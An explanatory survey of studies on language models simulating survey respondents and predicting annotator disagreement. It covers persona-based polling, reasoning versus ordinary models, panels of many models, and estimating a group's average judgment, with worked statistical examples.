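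The sampling temperature may account for some of the shortfall. The researchers set it to 0.3, which makes a model's more probable answers even more likely. If GPT-4.1 correctly gave two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, sampling at this temperature would return the first one 94 percent of the time.

Bafna and colleagues wanted to know whether simulations could help survey designers choose questions, since a question that nearly everyone answers the same way is often not worth including. They compared the rankings of the 22 questions in the simulation and the survey using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

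| Questions ranked by | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned on 2025 answers | Fine-tuned on 2024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The original model predicted which questions would divide city from county residents, but was poor at predicting which would divide people in general. Sampling error among the residents doesn't explain this, because when the researchers split the residents into two random halves and ranked the questions by variance in each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

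The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on earlier answers from 85 people, with another 15 for validation. This raised the average variance to 0.09, close to the human level, and improved the ranking by variance enough to pass the test they had registered. With only 22 questions, some of the improvement could be due to chance. The fine-tuned models often spread their answers over the wrong options. Their answers differed detectably from the residents' on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 for the original model.

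### Predicting a person and predicting a population

A sample of simulated respondents can match a population's answers without predicting any individual's answers well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured both population-level and individual-level accuracy on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They tested two Claude models from Anthropic and two Llama models. They used one prompt to get a single answer from a person with a given demographic profile and another to get the probability of each answer.

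They compared the models with a simple lookup table built from half of the human respondents. For each person, the table returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. A model that had learned the modal answer for each kind of person should do about as well as the table.

These results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Divergence is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between the predicted and real shares for the whole population.

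| | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals, lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Accuracy for individuals, single answers | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy for individuals, most probable answer | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Divergence for the population, single answers | 0.082 | 0.274 |
| Divergence for the population, stated probabilities | 0.017 | 0.037 |

Asking the models for probabilities removed about four-fifths or more of the error in the population's shares, but improved accuracy for individuals by only a few points. None of the four models was more accurate for individuals than the lookup table on either survey. A logistic regression on the same demographics was more accurate than the lookup table on US attitudes, at 62.2 percent.

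On the values questions, the models' most probable answers often differed from the ones that people like the persona usually gave. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake on abortion. Sonnet was closer to the lookup table when Chen and colleagues scored all the probabilities instead of only the most probable answer. Its log loss on the values questions was 1.88, compared with 1.85 for the table.

Better models may not help much if the personas contain little relevant information. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) simulated 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed a 68-item survey about work. Each persona included the employee's age, education, position and similar details. The researchers also used these details in a regression fitted to other employees' answers. It predicted people's answers only 1 percent better than a forecast that gave everyone the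 same distribution of answers.

They also tested fourteen models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale. Averaged over all the personas, these probabilities were much closer to the employees' real distributions than the same models' rounded answers. But they predicted individuals' answers worse than other employees' answer shares did. A pollster who only needs the overall distribution should therefore use the probabilities rather than the rounded answers.

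### Too much difference between groups

Models can also exaggerate how much groups differ. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers was explained by a characteristic such as political leaning. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers. They call this stereotyping, and it was no weaker in the larger models.

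Giving each group its modal answer can cause some of this exaggeration. In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, group membership explains 29 percent of the variation in the labels but all of the variation in the predictions of a model that returns each group's more common label. The measure Chen and colleagues used can't by itself separate this effect from the effect of mistaken beliefs about groups in the training text.

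In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) distinguished two errors in simulated answers, too little disagreement within groups and exaggerated differences between them. They created a persona for each of 14,000 real people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how important they considered 21 values, such as following traditions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions about social and political attitudes, which the real people had also answered.

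The researchers used a regression to find out how much of the variation in answers the persona explained. In this table, 1 is the variance of the real people's answers:

| Variance of answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

By the law of total variance, if a model gave its best estimate of each person's rating, those estimates would have a variance of only about 0.19 here. The variance of Gemini's answers was more than four times as large, close to that of the real answers. But most of Gemini's variance came from differences between personas, whereas most of the variance in the real answers came from differences between people with the same persona.

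Some of the unexplained human variance must be measurement error, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Even if half of the human variance were error, the persona would account for only about 38 percent of the rest, compared with about 70 percent of the variance in each model's answers.

Repeating a question doesn't reproduce the human disagreement missing from simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for 1,000 personas. The variance between repetitions was only 12 percent of the human variance that the personas didn't explain.

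The models relied heavily on values whose wording resembled the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of what the persona could predict about the answer. Among real people, it accounted for 14 percent, and their country mattered more.

The models' answers were also concentrated on fewer options than people's. On average, the most common option received about 46 percent of each model's answers, compared with 30 percent of people's. On interest in politics, the most common human answer was "hardly interested", at 35 percent, but Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80 percent of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89 percent. A fifth of people said they were not interested at all, an answer the models gave for only one persona in a thousand.

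### Adding disagreement back

Raising the temperature can make simulated answers more varied, but the same persona may then give different answers each time it is asked. Real people who disagree with their group often keep disagreeing with it, so a useful simulation should reproduce that consistency as well as the overall spread of answers.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested this on three US surveys. In one, 622 people answered 14 questions on topics like climate policy and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. The personas included each person's demographics, party and ideology.

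Before any correction, the standard deviation of answers within each party was 91 percent of the human level for Qwen3.8-27B, 56 percent for Gemma-4-26B and 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The result for GPT-6.1-Sol isn't strictly comparable, because the model answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another.

The researchers then tried common remedies on Qwen, including higher temperatures, instructions to avoid following a party line, and longer life stories. These reduced the excessive correlation between opinions on different issues. But when the same persona answered twice, its answers were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as people's were after ten days. Sharpening the probabilities made the personas consistent again, but each party's answers then converged on that party's modal answers.

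Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting reasons to differ from its party. They randomly assigned each one a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and positions on particular issues that were more liberal or conservative than its party's. Personas with less interest in politics departed from the party line more often, as political scientists have found in real voters. They then sharpened each persona's answers to make them consistent and adjusted the totals to match real results for each party.

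With Qwen, these personas were 95 percent as consistent as people. The error in the correlations between their opinions was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for ordinary personas made similarly consistent. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the simulation was still much less accurate than a second survey.

The researchers assigned the differences at random, so the method can restore a realistic amount of disagreement within a party, but it doesn't identify which real people disagree. The final adjustment also requires real results for the same questions, so a pollster couldn't apply it to a question nobody has asked yet.

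## Reasoning models asked to predict how annotators will disagree

When researchers used a model to simulate survey respondents, the results were closer to the public's answers if they asked for the probability of each answer instead of one answer per persona. An annotation project could similarly ask a model what share of annotators would call a comment toxic. Reasoning models seem well suited to this task because they write out many intermediate steps before answering and could use them to consider how different people might read the comment. But their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses math and coding problems with one correct answer. This training might teach them to settle on a single answer even when annotators would disagree.

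Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested which of these effects is stronger in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

### Sixty ways of asking

Ni and colleagues compared five pairs of models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each pair had a reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series and a counterpart with ordinary post-training, which the paper calls an RLHF model. The researchers prompted the RLHF models either to answer immediately or to reason step by step first, which gave three reasoning settings at each of the five sizes. They tested each combination with and without five worked examples in the prompt, and with two readouts, making 60 setups.

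In one method, the model stated the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. In the other, it was asked ten times for the most likely label, and its answers were counted.

The items came from the Gab Hate Corpus, GoEmotions and HelpSteer2. The researchers turned GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators had marked for emotions, into three yes-or-no tasks (positive, negative and ambiguous emotions). In HelpSteer2, annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. Every item had at least four annotators. For each of the five tasks, the researchers drew 1,000 items at random and also assembled 200 high-disagreement items, on which at least two annotators and between a third and a half of the panel had dissented.

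The prompts included the annotation guidelines and instructions to consider how ambiguous wording, culture and social context might lead annotators to choose different labels.

### Ranking disagreement and measuring its size

Variance correlation is the correlation, across items, between the variance of the annotators' labels and the variance implied by the model's predicted share. If a share p of annotators choose a label, the variance is p(1 − p). A high correlation means that the model predicts more disagreement on items where annotators disagree more.

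Distributional alignment is the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better despite the name. When there are only two options, it equals the total variation distance that Meister and colleagues used for opinion polls.

Ni and colleagues give an example of why both are necessary. Suppose 40 percent of annotators choose a label for one item and 50 percent for another, while the model predicts 10 and 20 percent:

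| | Actual share | Actual variance | Predicted share | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Second item | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The model ranks the two items correctly by disagreement, so its variance correlation is 1. But it predicts much less disagreement than there was, and its average distance from the real shares is 0.30. Variance correlation also doesn't show which side is larger, since shares of 20 and 80 percent have the same variance.

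The distance also doesn't measure whether a model ranks items correctly. If the real shares for two items are 33 and 40 percent, a model that predicts 40 and 33 is off by 7 points on average but ranks the items backward. A model that predicts 15 and 40 is off by 9 points on average but ranks them correctly. A website that wants to send contested comments to human moderators might prefer the second model, while one that wants to report how many people would object needs accurate shares.

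### What the comparisons found

The researchers matched setups that differed in only one respect and counted how often one beat the other. These are the percentages of comparisons won (the figure of 64 is a count from the paper's printed scores):

| | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Majority label (F1), random items | Distance, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
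| Stated percentages beat repeated sampling | 95.0 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 98.3 |
| RLVR models beat RLHF models | 40.0 | 62.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning beats none, RLHF models | 64 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |

The method used to get predictions from the models had the most consistent effect. On high-disagreement items, asking models to state percentages beat sampling in 118 of 120 comparisons, though sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

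However, the prompts for the two readouts asked different questions. The sampling prompt asked how the majority of annotators would label the item. A model that always answered correctly would give the same label in all ten samples, which implies no disagreement. On items where a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, its distance from the real shares would be between 0.33 and 0.50, and most of the sampled results fall in that range. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well sampling would work if each sample stood for one annotator. It does show developers that repeatedly asking a model for the majority's label won't reveal how large the minority is.

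The other rows of the table, and the results below, use stated percentages only. Step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models on every measure, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to destroy information about dissent. Ni and colleagues also made the reasoning models reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", but this changed little. Worked examples improved predictions for the Gab posts but made them worse for the chatbot replies, where they increased the distance in every comparison. Larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 86.7 percent of 30 settings, but they were better on high-disagreement items in only 56.7 percent.

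### What counts as a win

The paper's detailed scores support a narrower conclusion than the 18 percent figure, which suggests that reasoning models are far worse at predicting contested items. The scores match the reported percentages only if a reasoning model must beat its RLHF counterpart under both prompts, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to count as winning. If the reasoning model and both RLHF setups were equally good, the reasoning model would win about a third of the time, not half.

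On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models won about half of the 50 comparisons against RLHF models that answered immediately, and 11 against RLHF models that reasoned step by step. The experiment therefore shows that prompting an ordinary model to reason worked better than using a reasoning model, but it does not show that reasoning models did worse than ordinary models that answered immediately.

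By the same standard, the reasoning models did well on random items, where they won 62 percent of the comparisons. Ni and colleagues describe their results on random items as mixed, although this one is statistically significant by their own test.

The high-disagreement items also favor a model that predicts disagreement everywhere. The real shares there all lie between one third and two thirds, so a model that always predicted 50 percent would have an average distance of at most 0.167. The language models' averages for each task range from 0.19 to 0.29. A low distance can therefore be misleading. ModernBERT, a small model the researchers trained on human labels, had the lowest distance of any model on the high-disagreement chatbot replies, 0.094, but its variance correlation on random items from that task was 0.003, which means it had learned almost nothing about which replies were contested.

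Chance also affects which items enter the high-disagreement set. If 25 percent of people would call a post hateful, four random annotators split evenly 21 percent of the time. The post would then count as a high-disagreement item with 50 percent of annotators calling it hateful, and a model that correctly predicted 25 percent would appear to understate dissent by half.

The results on the two sets of items suggest that reasoning models tend to predict less disagreement, so they do worse on items chosen for disagreement and better on ordinary items, where annotators agree more. Soft labels had the opposite effect on the classifiers of sexist Arabic comments.

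### Whether training on single answers is to blame

Ni and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for single correct answers makes it worse at representing several defensible ones. To look for a mechanism, they read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In about 85 percent of cases, R1's reasoning applied the guidelines as if all annotators would follow them the same way, while V3's took account of people with different backgrounds. V3 also predicted more disagreement than R1 in 87.5 percent of the cases.

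One post accuses technology companies of meeting secretly to steal an election because the left is desperate to win. R1 reasoned that "the left" is not a protected group, while V3 reasoned that people on the left might find the post offensive. But considering more points of view didn't always make V3 more accurate. It predicted that 60 percent of annotators would call the slogan "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, and R1 predicted 30 percent, but no annotators did.

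The quantitative evidence for the explanation is weak because most of the reasoning models were not themselves trained with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained only R1, the largest, this way. It produced the other four by distillation, fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 had generated. The distilled models won only 4 of their 40 comparisons on high-disagreement items, while R1 won 5 of 10. R1's average distance on these items was 0.227, slightly better than V3's 0.236 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.238 with it.

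The poor result therefore comes almost entirely from the distilled models. They may have learned R1's habit of applying the guidelines literally, or fine-tuning on long worked solutions may have weakened some other ability. Separating these explanations would require training one model with and without verifiable rewards and changing nothing else. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

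### Small models that learned from annotators

The researchers also fine-tuned two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on the annotators' real shares for 1,250 to 2,000 items per task. These models read a text and output a number without writing any reasoning. The table compares DeBERTa's variance correlation on random items with the best score of any language model that stated percentages:

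| | DeBERTa, trained on annotators' shares | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | 0.554 | 0.461 |
| Positive emotions | 0.336 | 0.274 |
| Negative emotions | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.020 | 0.230 |

DeBERTa did better than the language models on four of the five tasks, even though the comparison favored the language models by taking their highest score from many setups. DeBERTa may have failed on the chatbot replies because the training set was smaller or because two long replies are hard to compare. Where annotators' individual labels exist, a developer can evidently predict disagreement better with a small model trained on them than with a far larger model that has only the guidelines.

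### Emotions and the uncertainty about them

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similar gap with newer models. They kept all 28 of GoEmotions' categories, including "neutral", and chose 2,000 comments with varying amounts of annotator agreement. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labeled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers compared the resulting label shares with the annotators' using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 in their version.

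They also calculated the entropy of each set of shares and checked whether a model's labels varied more on comments where people's labels varied more. The comparison model was RoBERTa, a small model trained on the GoEmotions labels.

| | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
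| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |

The language models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence, but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini. The 2,000 comments came from the full corpus, so RoBERTa's lead may be inflated if some of them were also in its training data.

The paper's title overstates how well the models capture labels. Even on comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, so some of the gap must come from choosing different emotions rather than from missing disagreement. Three of the four models labeled comments as disapproval much more often than people did. All four followed people's labels best for emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude, and poorly for emotions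 that depend on context, such as realization.

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the shares. Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models. For each emotion, it fits a curve that converts the model's share into an estimate of the human share. The curve never falls, so it preserves the order of the model's predictions. They fitted the curves on four-fifths of the comments and tested them on the rest. The divergence fell by 12.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 11.8 percent for Claude Haiku and 14.4 percent for Llama, but rose from 0.453 to 0.471 for Qwen. Every corrected model remained far from RoBERTa's 0.299.

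Qwen had the lowest divergence before correction, but this didn't mean it was the best model of people's judgments. On a second dataset, where annotators rated how pleasant, exciting and dominant a sentence felt, Qwen again had the lowest average error because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. They varied only about half as much as people's ratings and followed them less closely than GPT-5.4-mini's did.

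The prompt asked which emotions the text expressed, not how annotators would disagree. The experiment therefore tests whether variation in a model's own answers can substitute for variation among people. A model asked to state the percentages might do better, as in Ni and colleagues' comparison.

### How many people 32 models are worth

If one model's answers vary too little, a developer might try to restore the variety by asking many different models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated how much this helps. They gave 32 models from ten companies 1,000 items from each of three language inference tasks. Each item had labels from 100 people. Every model gave one label per item, and they compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did.

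Their measure of effective panel size asks how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human shares as accurately as the models do. Take the comment that 70 percent of people call acceptable and 30 percent call toxic. A panel of m random people gives shares that differ from 70 and 30 by luck, with an expected squared error, summed over both labels, of

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / m = 0.42 / m

If all 32 models answer "acceptable", their shares are 100% and 0%, and the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Setting 0.42/m equal to 0.18 gives m = 2.33, so the 32 models are about as accurate as two and a third people. When every model gives the modal answer, the effective size is the majority's share divided by the minority's, regardless of the number of models. Here that is 7/3, and on an evenly divided comment it would be 1.

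For real items, the researchers average both errors over the whole dataset before dividing. The 32 models were worth 2.30, 3.75 and 3.45 people on the three inference tasks. A somewhat different set of 32 models was worth 1.49 people on 1,000 online comments judged for toxicity.

The models did not all make the same mistakes. A second measure compares how varied the models' errors are with how varied people's would be, and by this measure the panels were equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people on the inference tasks. But varied errors can still leave the average wrong, so this diversity doesn't ensure accurate shares.

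Adding models helps only with errors that they don't share. If v is the average variance of a single model's errors across items and c is the average covariance between two models' errors, the average of m models has an expected error variance of

c + (v − c) / m

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but c stays the same. If the models' errors were unrelated, averaging 32 models would leave 1/32 of the variance, or about 3 percent. Instead, 34 to 44 percent remained on the inference tasks and 57 percent on the toxicity comments.

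Li and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people on the three inference tasks, assuming that new models resembled the existing ones. The 32 models had already reached at least 94 percent of each limit. Subtracting a fixed correction from the shares would also help little, because an overall lean toward particular labels explained at most 11 percent of the error. Most of the error came from mistakes that the models shared on particular items.

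Choosing more diverse models worked better than adding more models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them to increase diversity without losing accuracy. This raised the panel's effective size by 11 to 33 percent. The replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy but shared fewer mistakes with the other models. On one inference task and the toxicity comments, five models chosen this way came closer than all 32 to the shares of people choosing each label. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected and scored the panels on the same items.

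The low numbers also depend on how the models' answers were collected. Each model gave a single label at temperature 0, which discards any probability it assigned to other labels before the panel's answers are combined. If a single model correctly stated that 70 percent of people would call the comment acceptable, its squared error would be zero, lower than the expected error of any finite panel of people. The study shows that collecting one answer from each of many models doesn't reproduce human variety, but it leaves open how well averaging their stated percentages would work.

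### Where models disagree with one another

The disagreement that remains between models is informative. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts from each study without discussing them. Thirteen language models followed the same written instructions.

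The measure of disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. It is zero when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| | Texts on which the three people agreed | Texts on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided people as on the texts people agreed on. The pattern also appeared with annotations from other people. In a study of nostalgic political language, disagreement among the models was 0.163 where the original annotators agreed and 0.304 where they didn't.

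Nakamura and colleagues took two of the studies and chose the ten texts from each on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five political scientists with relevant expertise labeled them, two for one study and three for the other. Pairs of experts agreed 93 percent of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60 percent of the time on those with the least. The sample is small, but it suggests that disagreement among models can identify texts that even specialists find difficult.

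This is consistent with the low effective panel sizes, because models can disagree more on the items that divide people and still disagree less than people do. Similarly, a prediction can have a high variance correlation and poor distributional alignment. When three people split two to one, 2p(1 − p) is 0.444. The models averaged about 0.25 on those texts, which is roughly the value for a panel of 13 with two dissenters. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers selected these texts for the split, but the models probably still understate the disagreement.

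Nakamura and colleagues consider models equivalent to attentive people because of how often the two agree. On the studies with lower human agreement, the three people's average chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.28, while all but the weakest model agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. But in the 70–30 example, a model that always gives the modal answer also agrees with people more than they agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't show that a model preserves dissent.

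Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. In a study of what advisers told leaders during international crises, rewriting the instructions raised agreement among the three annotators from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed with them more. Models may detect this kind of disagreement more easily than disagreement that comes from people's values or experience. The study probably revealed little of the second kind, because its annotators were all doctoral students in political science.

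The researchers recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree and use them to improve the instructions. If some texts remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. For example, if 30 of 100 texts are clearly about taxes and another 10 could reasonably go either way, the share about taxes is between 30 and 40 percent. People also have to check a random sample that includes texts on which all the models agree, to find out how many of those are ambiguous too.

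## When the group's average judgment is the thing to be predicted

Sometimes a developer needs only one number about a group, such as the average toxicity rating that women would give a comment. One woman's rating is a poor estimate because it may be far from the average. A model whose answers stay near the center can give a closer estimate, even though it would be a bad substitute for a sample of women.

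*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a group's average judgment as an unknown quantity that both people and models can estimate. People can estimate it by direct annotation, where members of the group give their own labels, or by perspective-taking, where annotators estimate how the group would respond.

### A biased model against an unbiased person

Suppose women's ratings of a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The rating of one woman chosen at random is an unbiased estimate of that mean, because over many random choices the ratings would average 2.0. But its expected squared error is the variance of the ratings, 1.2² = 1.44. A model that always answers 2.5 is always too high by 0.5, so its squared error is only 0.5² = 0.25.

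For any estimator, expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates. A single model estimate therefore beats a single direct annotation whenever

model's bias² + model's variance < variance of ratings within the group

As with the panels of language models, averaging several estimates removes only the errors that they don't share. If c is the correlation between two estimators' errors, the average of k estimates has an expected squared error of

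bias² + c × variance + (1 − c) × variance / k

Women chosen at random who give their own ratings have no bias and uncorrelated errors, so their average has an error of 1.44/k. Perspective-takers may share misconceptions. In this table, they have an assumed bias of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.25:

| People averaged | Women's own ratings | People's estimates of the average | Model |
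|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Six women's own ratings are enough to beat the model. The perspective-takers never do, because their error can't fall below 0.32.

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, had already measured this kind of break-even point. He calculated how many people's answers a researcher must average to match the quality of GPT-4's on four English datasets from the psychology of language. The number was above one for every dataset, but as low as two.

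### Predicting what women, men and non-binary people find toxic

Amin and colleagues tested their argument on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own judgment of each comment. Other people, and language models from several companies, then estimated the share of each group that had called the comment toxic, without seeing the labels.

For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models in the main comparison had a lower squared error than a single human estimate, even when the human belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, while the models had less bias and much less variance. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

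As the formula predicts, averaging estimates from more human perspective-takers helped at first and then made little difference. Averaging repeated estimates from one model barely improved on its first estimate, because the estimates were nearly identical. Combining models from different companies reduced the error a little, but the combination was often worse than the best single model.

People also made larger errors when predicting the judgments of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women predicted men's judgments. Amin and colleagues suggest that two biases reinforce each other. A woman may picture an unrepresentative set of men and also project her own standards onto them. If each bias lowers her estimate by 10 percentage points, the combined squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, twice the total from squaring each bias separately and adding the results. They argue that a model's two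 biases come from different stages of training and so are less likely to shift its estimate in the same direction. The experiment measured only the total error, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) report an even larger advantage in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. In their data, 555 Americans rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate a behavior is in a given situation, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behavior and situation, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Three later models beat between 96 and 98.7 percent of participants.

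But the participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average. Someone who knew every average exactly but disagreed with many of them would have scored badly. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are largely reporting a shared norm. Amin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they also asked people to predict the group's judgment.

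A low average error can also hide large mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people's average rating was 7.72. It rated reading in church at 2.73, while people's average was 6.43. The models' errors were correlated, so asking several models wouldn't reliably correct such mistakes.

### What the average leaves out

In the example with women's ratings, the model's answer of 2.5 doesn't show whether women agree. All of these groups have a mean of 2:

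| Ratings in the group | Variance | People needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 18% give 0, 64% give 2, 18% give 4 | 1.44 | 6 |
| Half give 0, half give 4 | 4.00 | 16 |

The model's error is 0.25 in every row. Its advantage over one annotator is largest in the last row, where nobody holds the average view. Disagreement within a group therefore makes the model look better as an estimator, even though the average describes people less well. Reporting the standard deviation as well would help, but it wouldn't show whether anyone holds the average view. If 43 percent gave 1, 43 percent gave 3 and 7 percent gave each extreme, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as in the second row, though nobody would have given 2.

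Yes-or-no labels avoid this problem because their average is the share of annotators who said yes. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic, so the models' answers could reflect how much each group disagreed.

However, a model can beat one annotator without predicting the group's average judgment well. When 30 percent of a group would call a comment toxic, one member's label has an expected squared error of 0.21. A model that answers "0 percent" has an error of 0.09, although it predicts no dissent. If the minority's share were between a sixth and a quarter on every comment, a model that always gave the modal judgment with certainty would be as accurate as the average of three to five people's labels, which is the range Amin and colleagues report. Their models may well have estimated the splits better than this, but the comparison with direct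 labels can't show it. Researchers could test it by comparing predicted and real shares on contested comments.

A researcher also cannot turn one accurate average into a sample by asking the model repeatedly. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that generating too many simulated answers produces false precision. Suppose 40 percent of simulated respondents say yes when 30 percent of people would. Ten thousand simulated answers give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 41 percent, which excludes the true value. The paper proposes choosing a number of simulated answers small enough that the interval is wide enough to account for the gap between the model and people. For yes-or-no questions, that number also measures how many human respondents the model is equivalent to.

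Human crowds can gain much more from size than crowds of model answers do. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, GPT-4o started ahead of people, but human crowds improved steeply with size and overtook it. In one comparison, human crowds reached 99.8 percent accuracy and crowds of GPT-4o answers reached 95.9 percent. Different people make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out when their answers are combined.

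### Groups that models estimate less well

Amin and colleagues expect models to have more bias when a group is small or narrowly defined, because the training text contains less writing from its members. They tested this on 350 chatbot conversations, each with more than 100 safety judgments. Error rose for all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But for many models, error fell as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with no education beyond high school.

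Noise in the target could explain some of the increase. If 30 percent of a group would call a conversation unsafe, a prediction of exactly 30 percent has an expected squared error of 0.0035 against the average of sixty annotators and 0.021 against the average of ten. The dataset also doesn't include people's estimates of how others would judge, so it can't show whether people would have estimated the narrower groups better.

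Amin and colleagues also tested whether estimators could predict how two groups differ in their judgments of the toxicity comments. A model that gives the same percentage for men and non-binary people can have a low error for both without predicting any difference between them. For each comment, the researchers subtracted one group's share from the other's, then correlated the real differences with the predicted ones. The correlation for men and non-binary people was 0.31 when human annotators estimated their own group, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the larger models with reasoning turned on. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. The evidence of a human advantage is suggestive, because the researchers tested 19 models and the differences for non-binary people were only moderately significant.

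Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", and Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not its target. It predicted that 42 percent of them would find the comment toxic, but 89 percent did. Amin and colleagues use the term criterion drift for applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people respond. It was the most common pattern in the Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 reasoning they inspected. The effect on accuracy depended on the model's estimates without reasoning. Reasoning also lowered the estimates of the smaller Qwen3 8B, but this made them more accurate because they had been too high.

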